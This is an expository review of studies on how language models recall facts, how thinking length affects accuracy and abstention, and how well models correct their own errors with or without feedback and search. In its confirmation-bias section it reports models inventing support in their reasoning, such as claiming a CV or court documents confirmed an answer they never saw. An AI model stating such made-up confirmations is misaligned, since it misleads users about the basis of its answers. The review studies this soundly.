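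Training that improves models' recall on other question sets has barely helped on SimpleQA, a set of difficult short questions with single answers, where models also score much lower. Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, rewarded models for answering trivia correctly without thinking, then tested them on questions about other facts. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 30.2% to 46.4% on Natural Questions, a collection of Google queries, but fell from 5.4% to 4.7% on SimpleQA. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b in a similar way but let it think. Its score rose from 60.1% to 70.0% on TriviaQA but only from 3.5% to 4.1% on SimpleQA.

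These results are consistent with the models having stored few of the SimpleQA answers. But this kind of training also works poorly when a model almost never produces a right answer to reward, so the results don't prove that the facts were missing.

### Why thinking helps with a simple question

Naming a bassist requires no calculation, so it is not obvious why thinking should help. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) studied this in three models whose thinking can be switched on and off: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. They used 1,000 questions from a corrected version of SimpleQA and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, which asks for facts such as who wrote a book or whom someone married.

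They collected 100 answers to each question and estimated pass@k, the probability that at least one of k answers is right. Thinking raised pass@k for every model on both sets of questions, and the advantage often grew with k. This suggests that thinking brings up answers that rarely or never appear without it. However, pass@k does not measure whether the model can pick out the right answer, so a user might not receive an answer that the model can recall.

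The researchers then tested whether the content of the thinking mattered. They replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, and had the model answer again. Every token a model processes adds computation, so even meaningless text gives it more computation before it answers.

| Gemini 2.5 Flash, accuracy of a single answer | SimpleQA-Verified | EntityQuestions |
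|---|---|---|
| No thinking | 20.6% | 45.7% |
| Repeated filler | 26.2% | 55.4% |
| Ordinary thinking | 27.9% | 56.9% |

The figures for ordinary thinking leave out 2.5% and 3.9% of the questions, so the comparison is approximate. Even so, filler seems to have produced most of the gain on a single attempt, though it clearly fell short of ordinary thinking over many attempts.

Using the sentence "Let me think." only once helped less, so the gain did not come only from switching the model into its thinking mode. In one example, the model was asked when the chemist Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. Without thinking, it answered 2019. With thinking, it correctly answered 2018, although it had only restated the question and planned a search it could not carry out. It also answered 2018 with the long filler, but not with a single "Let me think."

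On SimpleQA-Verified, results improved with more filler up to 2,048 tokens, then declined steadily at 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384.

Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts that the model had recalled while thinking, removed any that merely repeated the question or gave away the answer, and gave the rest to the same model with thinking off. This recovered most of the gain in pass@k from thinking, whereas meaningless text of similar length recovered much less. For example, the model could not name the tenth king of Nepal without thinking, but succeeded when given a list of the first nine that it had recalled earlier.

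Neither method gave the model outside information, since the filler contained none and the model produced the list of kings from its own weights. The results are therefore compatible with the theorem that more computation cannot add information about an answer beyond what is in the weights.

### When the recalled facts are false

A model that recalls facts while working out an answer can also invent them. Gekhman and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash use a search engine to check each fact from its thinking. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of final answers were right when every checked fact was true, and 26.4% were right when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

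Hard questions probably lead to both invented facts and wrong answers, so the two could occur together even if one did not cause the other. To account for this, the researchers compared different attempts at the same question. They plotted the accuracy of attempts containing a false fact against the accuracy of attempts without one, and fitted a line. The slopes were 0.84 and 0.86, where a line through the origin with a slope of 1 would mean no difference in accuracy.

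This supports a link between invented facts and wrong answers, but probably overstates how well the comparison isolates that link. Some of the accuracies were calculated from as few as ten attempts, and random error in the values on the horizontal axis flattens a fitted line even when there is no real effect. To show that a false fact causes a wrong answer, the researchers would have to insert one and measure what changes.

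Choosing only attempts whose recalled facts were all true would raise accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions. The selection relies on a search engine, so the model could not do it from its own knowledge.

### Longer thinking and more attempts to answer

Zhao and colleagues tested whether further thinking helps models that already think. They took 800 questions from SimpleQA, 600 from FACTS Parametric, which reflects common user interests, and 824 from FRAMES, whose questions combine several facts. They had 14 models answer closed-book and told most of them to answer only when sure and otherwise to say "I don't know".

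The way to lengthen thinking depended on the model. Some have a reasoning-effort setting, and others accept a token budget. For five open models, the researchers added the word "Wait" whenever the model was about to stop thinking, up to twelve times.

Longer thinking changed accuracy little in most cases. OpenAI's o4-mini generated more than eight times as much thinking at its highest setting, with almost no change on any benchmark. Claude Sonnet 4 gained less than two points when its thinking nearly tripled. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro were exceptions, each gaining more than six points on SimpleQA when their budget rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens. The smallest budgets had often cut off their thinking before it finished.

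Longer thinking often led to more wrong answers. On SimpleQA, the share of questions answered wrongly rose by 9 percentage points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini, more than 15 for GPT-5 mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b. This happened mainly because the models attempted questions they had previously declined. For gpt-oss-20b, 95.0% of the new wrong answers were to questions it had declined at low effort.

Longer thinking can also make a model abstain more often. Grok-3 mini gave fewer wrong answers with more thinking, but in 93.1% of the cases where a wrong answer disappeared on SimpleQA, the model had abstained rather than found the right answer. Voting among up to 15 separate answers also reduced errors mostly through abstention. Longer thinking may therefore affect whether a model names a date when it doesn't know someone's birthday.

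Other benchmarks show that longer thinking doesn't always lead to more false answers. *PhantomBench* (2026) asks models about things that do not exist. Reasoning models answered falsely more often than other models, but raising gpt-oss-20b's effort from low to medium reduced its rate of false answers. The model often ran out of tokens before finishing at medium and high effort, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. *HalluHard* (2026) measures false statements over several turns of conversation and found that more reasoning effort did not consistently reduce errors.

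### Signs of confirmation bias

Zhao and colleagues found text in gpt-oss-20b's thinking that resembled confirmation bias, the tendency to look for support for what one already believes. One question was when the computer scientist John Mylopoulos became a fellow of AAAI, a professional society for artificial intelligence. At low effort, the model considered several years, wrote that it was uncertain and answered "I don't know". At high effort, it settled on 2005, but the correct answer is 1993.

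In the longer text, the model first proposed 2005 with a "maybe". It then suggested that his CV might list that year, and later described a list on the society's website that supposedly included him. By the end, it labeled the answer "fairly sure". The model had no access to the CV or the website. Early on, it had also falsely written that the society began naming fellows in 2001, which ruled out the correct year.

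Gemini 2.5 Flash made a similar error when asked the amount of a bail bond from 2006. With a thinking budget of 256 tokens, it abstained. With 512 tokens, it answered $2 million, but the correct amount was $3,000. Its thinking included a false statement that newspapers and court documents, which it had not consulted, confirmed the answer.

Zhao and colleagues also measured where a wrong final answer first appeared in gpt-oss-20b's thinking on SimpleQA. It appeared 45.7% of the way through at low effort and 17.2% at high effort. They interpret this as a sign that the model reaches wrong answers earlier at high effort and then repeatedly supports them.

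The measure is less informative than it seems because it depends on the text's total length. An answer that first appears after 100 tokens is about 45% of the way through a text of 220 tokens, but 17% of the way through one of 580. So the percentage could fall this much even if the answer appeared no sooner. The examples are better evidence, but they don't establish how often invented support changes an answer.

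### Switching thinking on and making it longer

Zhao and colleagues also compared models with thinking off and on, using the lowest effort or a small budget for most of them. Their results on SimpleQA largely explain the apparent conflict with the findings on recall. GPT-5's thinking can't be turned off completely, but at the minimal setting it produced almost none. The share of questions declined is what remains after subtracting the shares answered correctly and incorrectly.

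| Thinking off → on | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1% → 41.4% | 24.5% → 14.9% | 55.4% → 43.7% |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.0% → 22.1% | 82.4% → 40.6% | 2.6% → 37.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6% → 22.4% | 29.1% → 48.1% | 58.3% → 29.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0% → 25.9% | 37.5% → 46.3% | 39.5% → 27.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8% → 3.3% | 77.1% → 30.0% | 19.1% → 66.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 4.0% → 3.4% | 48.6% → 33.1% | 47.4% → 63.5% |

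GPT-5 gained 21 points with an average of 477 tokens of thinking. Making that thinking more than eight times as long raised accuracy little further and increased wrong answers by nine points. Ma and Hewitt found a similar pattern on TriviaQA, where gpt-oss-20b scored 45.2% without thinking and 60.1% with its usual thinking, which averaged about 94 tokens. Adding an instruction to think step by step raised the score only to 61.2%.

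Some gains in the table are not clear evidence of recall. GPT-5 gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones, so it must have done more than attempt extra questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted many more questions, and about two thirds of the additional answers were wrong. It might have got the rest right without thinking if it had attempted them. Calderon's measurements are less affected because they leave out abstentions, which were rare.

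This pattern probably occurs because a small amount of thinking retrieves most of the stored facts that thinking can reach. The remaining facts are either missing from the weights or too hard to retrieve, and longer thinking gives the model more opportunities to invent support for a guess. Qwen3's results fit this explanation, since the two models had probably stored very few of the SimpleQA answers, and thinking made them abstain more often without making them more accurate.

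### From thinking first to revising a finished answer

Thinking before an answer resembles self-correction in some ways, and its effects can be described with the same keep and fix rates. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization*, compared Qwen3 models' answers to TriviaQA questions with thinking off and on. Their counts give these rates for three of the five sizes:

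| Qwen3 model | Right with thinking off | Right with thinking on | Keep rate | Fix rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 24.7% | 31.6% | 78.2% | 16.4% |
| 8B | 52.2% | 56.4% | 85.6% | 24.6% |
| 32B | 61.2% | 65.1% | 89.8% | 26.3% |

When it thought before answering, even the largest model got wrong about one in ten of the questions it had answered correctly without thinking. In many of these cases, the thinking contained phrases such as "But wait" and "I'm getting confused". Some answers would also have changed between two attempts without thinking, so thinking may not have caused every change from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

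The two answers were independent, whereas a model revising its answer has the first one in its prompt, and models often accept their own wrong answers. In the experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, Gemma 3 27B still gained 3.7 points on TriviaQA from revision, close to the gains of the larger Qwen3 models here. If the first answer came without thinking, a revision that includes thinking can plausibly recover some stored facts.

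There is less reason to expect a gain when the model has already thought before its first answer, because reviewing that answer is more like lengthening the thinking than switching it on. In the closest test, Zhao and colleagues added "Wait" when the model was about to stop, and accuracy rose and fell without consistently improving. However, the Qwen3 models, at least, seem to have stored few of the SimpleQA answers, so this result does not rule out gains on facts that a model has stored.

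Studies of models that check their own work while thinking also found that they fix few errors. *First Try Matters* (2025) found that, on mathematics problems, over 90% of the checks after a first candidate answer left it unchanged or still wrong. Usually fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025), the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 fixed only five failed answers by checking them afterward, and all five fixes were to the format. Mathematics problems depend less on recalling a particular fact, so these rates may not apply to factual questions.

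A direct test would first use Calderon's method to sort facts by whether the model had encoded them. The model would then answer a question about each fact, with thinking on for some questions and off for others, and revise its answer. None of these experiments did this, so the 40–65% recovery rate cannot be treated as the rate at which revision corrects wrong answers. It applies to encoded facts and to thinking before the answer.

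## Errors that models have the knowledge to fix

A model may leave an error uncorrected even though it knows enough to fix it. Researchers can identify such cases by planting an error and checking whether the model corrects it in some circumstances but not in others. Tsui (2025) did this in *Self-Correction Bench* and found that many models correct a mistake in a user's message but not the same mistake in their own text.

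### The same error in two places

In one of the simplest tests, Tsui asked what 1 + 1 equals and planted the answer 3. When the wrong answer was in the user's message, the model replied that it was incorrect and gave 2. When Tsui put the same sentence in the model's own reply, the model ended the reply there.

The full benchmark has 286 trivial questions like this one, 1,313 school mathematics problems with planted reasoning errors, and 448 harder mathematics problems with errors that language models had really made. For each model, Tsui calculated

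blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's text) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message).

A blind spot of zero means that the error's position makes no difference, and 100% means that the model never recovers from the error in its own text. The average over 14 models without reasoning training was 64.5%. Their average accuracies were:

| Position of the error | Trivial questions | School mathematics | Harder mathematics |
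|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own text | 49.9% | 18.3% | 20.0% |
| Model's own text, followed by "Wait" | 95.7% | 79.6% | 50.4% |
| User's message | 91.0% | 88.1% | 62.0% |

Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. The word contains no information about the problem, so the models must already have been able to work out the right answer.

Every planted answer in the benchmark is wrong, so it measures only how often models fix errors. Adding "Wait" might also make a model abandon a right answer, and it brought no consistent gain in Zhao and colleagues' tests on factual questions.

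The two conditions differ in who appears to have made the mistake and in whether the model has to keep writing. A model has to reply to a user, but it can stop after its own answer. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effects of these two differences.

Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, partly avoided this problem by asking the model to check its reasoning in every condition. They planted a false claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in the model's thoughts. In some trials they then repeated it, labelled as a user's message, a calculator's output or a memory entry. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, the model explicitly rejected the claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often with the most effective label. Repeating the claim within the model's thoughts hardly helped.

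Each combination had only 30 problems, all chosen because the model had at first failed to correct the claim. The labels also had little effect on final answers, because the models often worked out the right value without mentioning the wrong one.

### Evidence from inside the models

Tsui also looked for the cause in the internal activity of two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. He recorded this activity at the end of each error, once with the error in the user's message and once with it in the model's own text. Shifting the activity in the direction of the average difference between the two should make the model process its own error more as it would a user's.

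The shift raised Llama's accuracy on school mathematics from 1.9% to 25.8% after errors in its own text, compared with 65.2% after errors in a user's message. A random shift of the same size had no effect. "Wait" hardly changed the activity along this direction, so it probably works by a different mechanism.

Training data may explain the blind spot. Most examples in ordinary fine-tuning collections contain no words that signal a correction, such as "Wait" or "However". In two large collections of text from reasoning models, the median example contains 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. Tsui fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples from one of these collections, and its accuracy after its own errors in school mathematics rose from 1.9% to 36.3%. More than 98% of the examples were not about mathematics, so the model probably learned a habit of correcting itself rather than new mathematics.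 Its accuracy after users' errors fell from 65.2% to 55.6%, so part of the reduction in the blind spot came from this decline.

Reasoning models had a small blind spot or none. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 90.8% across the three sets after errors in its own text. DeepSeek-V3, which has no separate thinking stage, scored 56.7% without "Wait" and 90.2% with it.

### Errors that the models made themselves

Planted errors do not show how often models could fix the errors they make themselves, so Tsui took errors that three small models had made and failed to correct, and presented them to the same models in a user's message. The models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, depending on the model and the test. On factual errors, Llama-3.1-8B corrected about 14 of 130 and Qwen2.5-7B about 4 of 76.

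This is far below the rates for planted errors, probably because models can usually solve the problems with planted errors, while their own errors come mostly from problems they find hard. Tsui treats 4.3–10.8% as the minimum share of errors that the models had the knowledge to catch. The rest could be due to missing knowledge or some other failure. The 64.5% figure therefore doesn't mean models could fix most of their ordinary mistakes.

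The planted errors also did not involve arbitrary facts such as birthdays, which a model can't check by working through the question again.

*Cross-Context Review* (2026) proposes having models review their work in a new session, where the work appears as outside input. Tsui's results on natural errors suggest that this would help with some mistakes, but perhaps not many.

### Detecting, locating and repairing an error

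To correct a solution deliberately, a model has to detect that something is wrong, locate the faulty step and repair it. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested the last two abilities separately. They collected step-by-step solutions that Google's PaLM 2 wrote for five tasks, such as sorting words and tracking objects as people swap them. Human annotators marked the first mistake in each solution for four of the tasks, and a program did most of the marking for the fifth.

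GPT-4 was the best of five models at finding the mistakes. It identified the exact step, or correctly reported no mistake, in 52.9% of cases. Tyen and colleagues then had PaLM 2 return to the marked step, replace it and continue from there. This repaired 18% to 44% of the wrong answers, depending on the task, compared with 5% to 22% when PaLM 2 returned to a random step.

They concluded that the main obstacle was finding the error rather than fixing it. But even when the models were given the error's exact location, most wrong answers on every task stayed wrong. They also chose tasks that required no expert knowledge, so the results have little bearing on errors caused by missing facts.

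Later results on locating errors are mixed. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) found that models, especially larger ones, located their errors more precisely when they had written their reasoning in separate steps. But *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that models struggled to find a student's mistake even with a correct solution to read.

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) found that the strongest of three models corrected the smallest share of its errors. Each model answered 500 of the more complex GSM8K problems. For each wrong answer, Li asked the model whether its solution was correct and, in a separate test, told it to check the solution and fix any errors.

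| Model | First accuracy | Errors | Errors detected | Errors repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 94.0% | 30 | 17 (56.7%) | 5 (16.7%) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70.4% | 148 | 15 (10.1%) | 43 (29.1%) |
| GPT-3.5 | 66.4% | 168 | 137 (81.5%) | 45 (26.8%) |

Li suggests that stronger models make fewer but "deeper" errors, such as misunderstanding the problem, while weaker models make more calculation errors. This is plausible, since a model that rarely makes easy mistakes has few of them left to fix.

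However, the evidence is thin because DeepSeek made only 30 errors. Three more repairs would have brought its repair rate level with GPT-3.5's, and the 95% confidence interval for that rate, 6% to 35%, includes the rates of both other models. Some of the 30 errors may also be mistakes in the answer key, which revision can't fix.

The models sorted their own errors by type. The percentages for DeepSeek (44%, 33% and 22%) can't come from 30 errors but are consistent with nine. According to the abstract, hints about the error's location hurt all three models, but DeepSeek repaired eight errors with hints and five without. The models wrote the hints themselves, so the hints may often have pointed to the wrong step.

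A model can repair errors without detecting them. Claude Haiku judged only 15 of its wrong solutions to be wrong, yet repaired 43 when told to check and fix them. It probably solved some of the problems again without first identifying a mistake.

### Right answers that models abandon

Revision can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. In *Understanding the Dark Side of LLMs’ Intrinsic Self-Correction*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) asked models 3,270 yes-or-no questions from BoolQ and followed each answer with "Are you sure? Think and answer again." GPT-4o abandoned 11.3% of its right answers and Llama-3.1-8B abandoned 58.8%. Llama's accuracy fell from 69.6% to 49.2%, about the same as random guessing. Over ten rounds, GPT-3.5 changed its answer more than six times on 81.3% of the questions.

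Zhang and colleagues then estimated which answer each layer of Llama-3-8B favoured. The pattern across layers was very similar after "Are you sure?" and after "You are wrong." The model may therefore process a request to reconsider much as it would a statement that its answer is false.

They also removed parts of the prompt to measure how much each part influenced the final answer. When a model abandoned a right answer, the request to reconsider tended to have more influence than the original question. When the question was repeated after the request, GPT-4o abandoned 6.0% of its right answers, down from 11.3%.

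Fine-tuning on four to ten examples of a model keeping a right answer reduced this share to zero for GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama-3.1-8B. So few examples could hardly have taught the models new facts, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that the failures come from a tendency to change answers rather than a lack of knowledge. But the accuracy figures imply that Llama then fixed only about 2% of its wrong answers, so it had mostly learned not to change its answers, whereas GPT-4o fixed about a quarter of its wrong ones.

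A correct first answer is also weak evidence of knowledge on yes-or-no questions, because a guess is right half the time. Some of the correct answers that models later changed may have been lucky guesses.

In July 2026, Hu pointed out in *One Axis, No Brake* that a revision does harm exactly when the first answer was right. A filter that reliably blocked harmful revisions and let useful ones through would therefore have to distinguish right first answers from wrong ones.

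Hu tested how well signals such as a model's stated confidence and internal activity could separate right answers from wrong ones. Hu scored each signal by how often it ranked a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 50%. Across six families of models, the best signals scored between 64% and 89%. A classifier trained on the models' written reasons for revising could tell harmful revisions from useful ones no better than chance. Adjusting the models' internal activity changed how often they revised, but harmful and useful revisions rose and fell together.

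In these experiments, the models revised after learning that other models disagreed with them. For example, Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered that heat moves from a hand to an ice cube, then switched to the opposite answer because three other models had chosen it. The scores might differ for a model reviewing its answer alone, but the argument about the filter applies to any revision.

### Feedback that does not lead to a correction

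If models failed to fix their errors only because they didn't detect them, good feedback should be enough. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on nine tasks, including mathematics, science questions and trivia. Each time the solver, a Llama or Claude model, gave a wrong answer, GPT-4.1 mini wrote feedback with access to the correct answer and, if there was one, a full solution. A program masked the correct answer if it appeared in the feedback. The solver had up to ten attempts.

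Accuracy rose considerably, mostly in the first few attempts. Llama 4 Maverick reached 96.5% on GPQA, 10.6 points more than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. But every model's accuracy levelled off below its target, the level it would have reached by using all the feedback successfully. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, even the best models remained 15 to 25 points below their targets.

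Some of this was repetition. On multiple-choice questions, the models often kept choosing the same one or two options after learning that these were wrong. Having a model generate 25 answers and discard those it had already tried raised accuracy, but not to the target.

Jiang and colleagues had another model classify the errors that remained after ten attempts by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended thinking. The classifier labeled between 62.8% and 100% of them "feedback resistance", meaning that the feedback was clear and accurate but Claude failed to use it. On TriviaQA, the share was about 72%.

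That label may be misleading for questions of fact. Feedback on a mathematics problem can explain which step is wrong and how to fix it. Feedback on a birthday might say that the person was born in autumn, but a model that never stored the date would still have to guess among about 90 days, even if it accepted the feedback completely. However, Jiang and colleagues found no consistent relationship between the fame of the people and things in a question and Llama 3.3's accuracy after feedback. If missing facts were the main cause, obscure subjects would probably be harder.

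Small models can become more likely to repeat a mistake after being shown that it failed. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) tested six small models as agents that call software tools. Once the record included a failed call and its error message, the models wrote exactly that call on 19% of items, compared with 0% before the failure. Most of the effect came from the models' tendency to copy the call in the record, rather than from the error message.

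*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compared revisions made with and without outside feedback. On responses with deliberately introduced faults, a large model fixed the problem 86.3% of the time without feedback and 95.6% with it. A smaller model gained more from feedback, rising from 42.7% to 77.9%. On more natural examples, feedback raised the large model's rate from 70% to 89% and the smaller model's from 26% to 53%.

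In *More Yap Less Meaning*, Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026) tested whether small models could turn a correct answer into useful feedback for themselves. They gave eight models (1.5 to 8 billion parameters) their own wrong reasoning and the correct answer, and asked each to write a hint that did not reveal the answer. Each model then retried the question with its hint.

Average accuracy rose by only 4.4 points. The models retried only the questions they had got wrong, so some of the gain may have come from the extra attempt alone. Many hints were too general or contained faulty logic. Longer hints tended to go with smaller gains. In a manual check of 100 questions of similar difficulty, the longer hints were mostly noise.

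Igitkhanian and Arakelyan argue that a model which can't correct itself after seeing the answer is unlikely to do so without it. The argument is reasonable for errors that require the model to explain what went wrong, but less convincing for missing facts, because the model needs the answer itself, which the hint had to leave out.

A model that has never stored a fact needs outside information to correct itself, but that information may not be enough, because the model also has to give it more weight than its earlier answer and use it correctly. *Feedback Friction* and the small-model study don't show how often a model would reject a missing fact stated outright, because both left the correct answers out of the feedback.

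## Supplying the missing fact, or declining to answer

*Feedback Friction* withheld the right answers, but in November 2026 Jin and colleagues tested what happens when a model receives the missing facts. Their smallest model, Qwen3.5-9B, answered 5% of a set of factual questions correctly on its own and 72% when relevant passages came with the questions. Nothing the model wrote for itself improved its accuracy by a comparable amount.

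### Changing one thing at a time

Jin and colleagues wanted to separate the effects of several aids that developers usually combine. They gave 1,872 tasks from nine benchmarks to four models: Qwen3.5-9B, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol. For each model they varied the prompt instructions, the limits on length and time, and the harness, which is the program that passes a task to the model and handles its response. Each comparison changed only one of these. They ran every combination three times, for a total of nearly 900,000 attempts.

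The harness had four versions, each adding something to the one before:

- **Minimal:** the benchmark's own prompt.
- **Interface:** a standard format for the answer, or standard rules for using tools.
- **Error feedback:** error messages and up to three retries. On questions that involve no tools, the program asks again only if it can't find an answer in the expected place.
- **Reflection:** one revision of the finished response, with no word on whether it was right.

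No version had access to the correct answers. On closed-book questions, the reflection step is therefore intrinsic self-correction.

The added instructions, which Jin and colleagues call skills, closely resemble Reflexion's notes and ProTeGi's edited prompts. Qwen wrote them using training questions, and they did not change during the tests. One kind came from a single request for general advice, another from repeated edits scored on training questions, and a third from lessons Qwen drew from its successes and failures. On SimpleQA, a set of difficult short questions, the lessons did no better in validation than the short human-written instructions they started from, so the researchers used the human-written ones.

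On the 300 SimpleQA test questions, only the choice of model affected scores much. Averaged over skills and harnesses, the best model scored 60.85 points more than the worst. The best skill raised the average score by 0.13 points, a larger budget raised it by 0.10, and no harness did better than the minimal one. GPT-5.6-sol, for example, scored 69.4% with the minimal harness and 68.8% with reflection.

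Qwen scored 10.7% with the minimal harness and about 5% with each of the other harnesses. Jin and colleagues do not explain the drop. The standard format may have left Qwen less room to write before answering, and it offered "I don't know" as an option.

The aids did just as little when Jin and colleagues tried each of them on 267 SimpleQA questions that Qwen had failed in one run. Running Qwen again fixed one, error feedback fixed one, a larger budget fixed three, and the human-written instructions fixed four. GPT-5.6-sol answered 175 correctly, but using it replaces Qwen rather than correcting it.

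Jin and colleagues describe the problem as missing knowledge, but they apply that label to any wrong answer on SimpleQA, whether Qwen never stored the fact or failed to recall it. They also ran Qwen with thinking switched off, which probably kept it from recalling some facts it had stored. However, thinking did not improve the SimpleQA results of two earlier Qwen models of similar size, so missing facts are likely the main cause of the wrong answers.

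### Giving Qwen the facts

Jin and colleagues also asked Qwen the same 300 questions with different kinds of access to knowledge. They used the interface harness and ran each condition once. The last column of the table is the remainder after subtracting the right and wrong answers, and should be mostly "I don't know".

| What Qwen received | Right | Wrong | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 15 (5.0%) | 263 | 22 |
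| Facts from its own training questions | 19 (6.3%) | 251 | 30 |
| An instruction to request facts it could not recall | 6 (2.0%) | 45 | 249 |
| The same instruction, with passages in reply to requests | 180 (60.0%) | 54 | 66 |
| Passages with every question | 216 (72.0%) | 34 | 50 |
| Notes on the source pages | 130 (43.3%) | 96 | 74 |
| The same notes, cut to the length of the training facts | 39 (13.0%) | 44 | 217 |

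The training facts were 90 questions with their answers, none of them in the test. With these facts, Qwen got four more answers right, a difference that chance could easily explain. Like the labelled birthdays, the facts gave almost no information about other questions.

Using a better model to write the skills did not solve this problem. In another experiment, GPT-5.6-sol wrote two skills for Qwen from the training questions. GPT-5.6-sol can answer about two thirds of the SimpleQA test questions itself, but Qwen scored only about 7% with either skill, compared with 6.3% without one.

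The instruction to request missing facts told Qwen to answer only from facts it recalled, and otherwise to say "I don't know" and propose a search query. When the queries went unanswered, Qwen lost nine right answers but gave 218 fewer wrong ones. When the queries returned passages, its accuracy rose to 60%.

Qwen still did better when the passages came automatically, probably because it did not always ask when it needed to. The experiment used a setting that makes a model's responses almost repeatable, so Qwen's first responses may have been the same with and without the search step. If they were, Qwen answered 51 questions without asking for help and got 45 of them wrong. It asked for help on the other 249, then answered 174 correctly and nine incorrectly. On this assumption, the 45 wrong answers make up five sixths of its errors in the search condition.

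The set-up favoured retrieval. Jin and colleagues built the searchable collection from the pages that SimpleQA cites as sources for its answers, whereas an ordinary web search would have to find the right page first. Text was available for 293 of the 300 questions. They split the pages into 120-word chunks and gave Qwen the three that best matched the query. They say the experiment measures what happens once the information is available, and they regard the notes on the source pages as an upper bound rather than a practical method.

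The results also come from one small model, which graded its own answers. Neither limitation is likely to account for a rise of 55 points with passages on request (95% confidence interval 49 to 61) or 67 points with passages for every question (61 to 73). These intervals reflect only the choice of questions.

### Errors that leave a signal

Error feedback worked much better on other benchmarks. Jin and colleagues sorted Qwen's failures by whether the record of the attempt contained a signal, such as an error message or a missing answer. They then counted how many of these failures error feedback turned into successes.

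| Benchmark | Fixed, with a signal | Fixed, without a signal |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (finding an answer in a passage) | 76.9% | 1.3% |
| HotpotQA with passages | 63.5% | 1.8% |
| HotpotQA with search | 24.2% | 1.5% |
| Editing spreadsheets | 21.5% | 17.4% |
| Following operating procedures | 4.0% | 10.6% |

The procedures appear to be an exception, but only 25 of those failures had a signal, so the difference could be due to chance. On SQuAD, 98.7% of the repairs came after Qwen broke the answer format. It had usually found the right words in the passage but put them in the wrong place.

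The harness's design explains part of this pattern. On SQuAD and on HotpotQA with passages, the harness prompted the model again only when it could not find an answer in the expected place, so a wrong answer in the right format never triggered a retry. The comparison therefore doesn't show that Qwen would have ignored a hint about such an error.

An error signal is not always enough either. On a set of hard programming tasks, Qwen received error messages in 70% to 76% of attempts, depending on the skill, but repaired at most 2% of these errors. The messages showed that a test had failed but not what to change.

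A false birthday in the right format triggers no error message, because the program finds a date where it expects one. Reflection still applies to such errors because it revises every response, but it produced no average gain on SimpleQA.

### Search and longer thinking

Zhao and colleagues tested whether longer thinking becomes more useful when a model can look things up. They gave GPT-5 mini 200 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, each combining several obscure clues. One asks for the title of a 1980s animated film, given that a 2023 article analysed it as an allegory and that the article's author shares a name with a winner of a particular architecture medal.

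With a search tool, more computation raised accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut wrong answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without search, GPT-5 mini produced nearly 20 times as much thinking, but its accuracy did not change and its share of wrong answers rose by more than ten percentage points. Similarly, in the closed-book tests of longer thinking, extra thinking mostly changed how often a model attempted an answer.

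With the tool, a model that continues for longer can also run more searches and read more documents, so the gain could come from the additional documents, better reasoning about them, or both.

Researchers added search to self-correction in the first wave of these methods. In *CRITIC*, Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023) had a model answer a question, check the answer with Google, write a criticism based on what it found and then revise, up to three times. The model wrote its own queries and received up to 400 characters from the top result each time. They also tested the method without the search tool but with the same prompt, so the model had to write the evidence itself.

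ChatGPT was tested on 500 questions from each of three collections. One of these, AmbigNQ, is a version of Natural Questions that allows for ambiguous questions. The scores are the percentage of answers that exactly matched an accepted answer.

| ChatGPT | First answer | Revised with search | Revised without search | With search and oracle labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigNQ | 51.8% | 62.0% | 55.2% | 69.6% |
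| TriviaQA | 72.9% | 75.1% | 73.5% | 80.9% |
| HotpotQA | 32.7% | 40.3% | 33.1% | 44.3% |

Without search, most of the improvement disappeared. An older model, text-davinci-003, lost 2.2 points on AmbigNQ when it revised without search and gained 5.8 when it revised with search. ChatGPT gained 3.4 points on AmbigNQ without search, possibly because it recalled stored facts while revising, but the trial did not test what the model had stored.

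ChatGPT's results on mathematics were different. The tool there was a program that ran the model's Python code and reported the result. Revision raised its score on GSM8K from 72.5% to 78.2% with the tool and to 77.0% without it. A maths problem contains the numbers needed to check the solution, so losing the tool cost ChatGPT little. (The older model again did worse, losing 1.8 points without the tool.)

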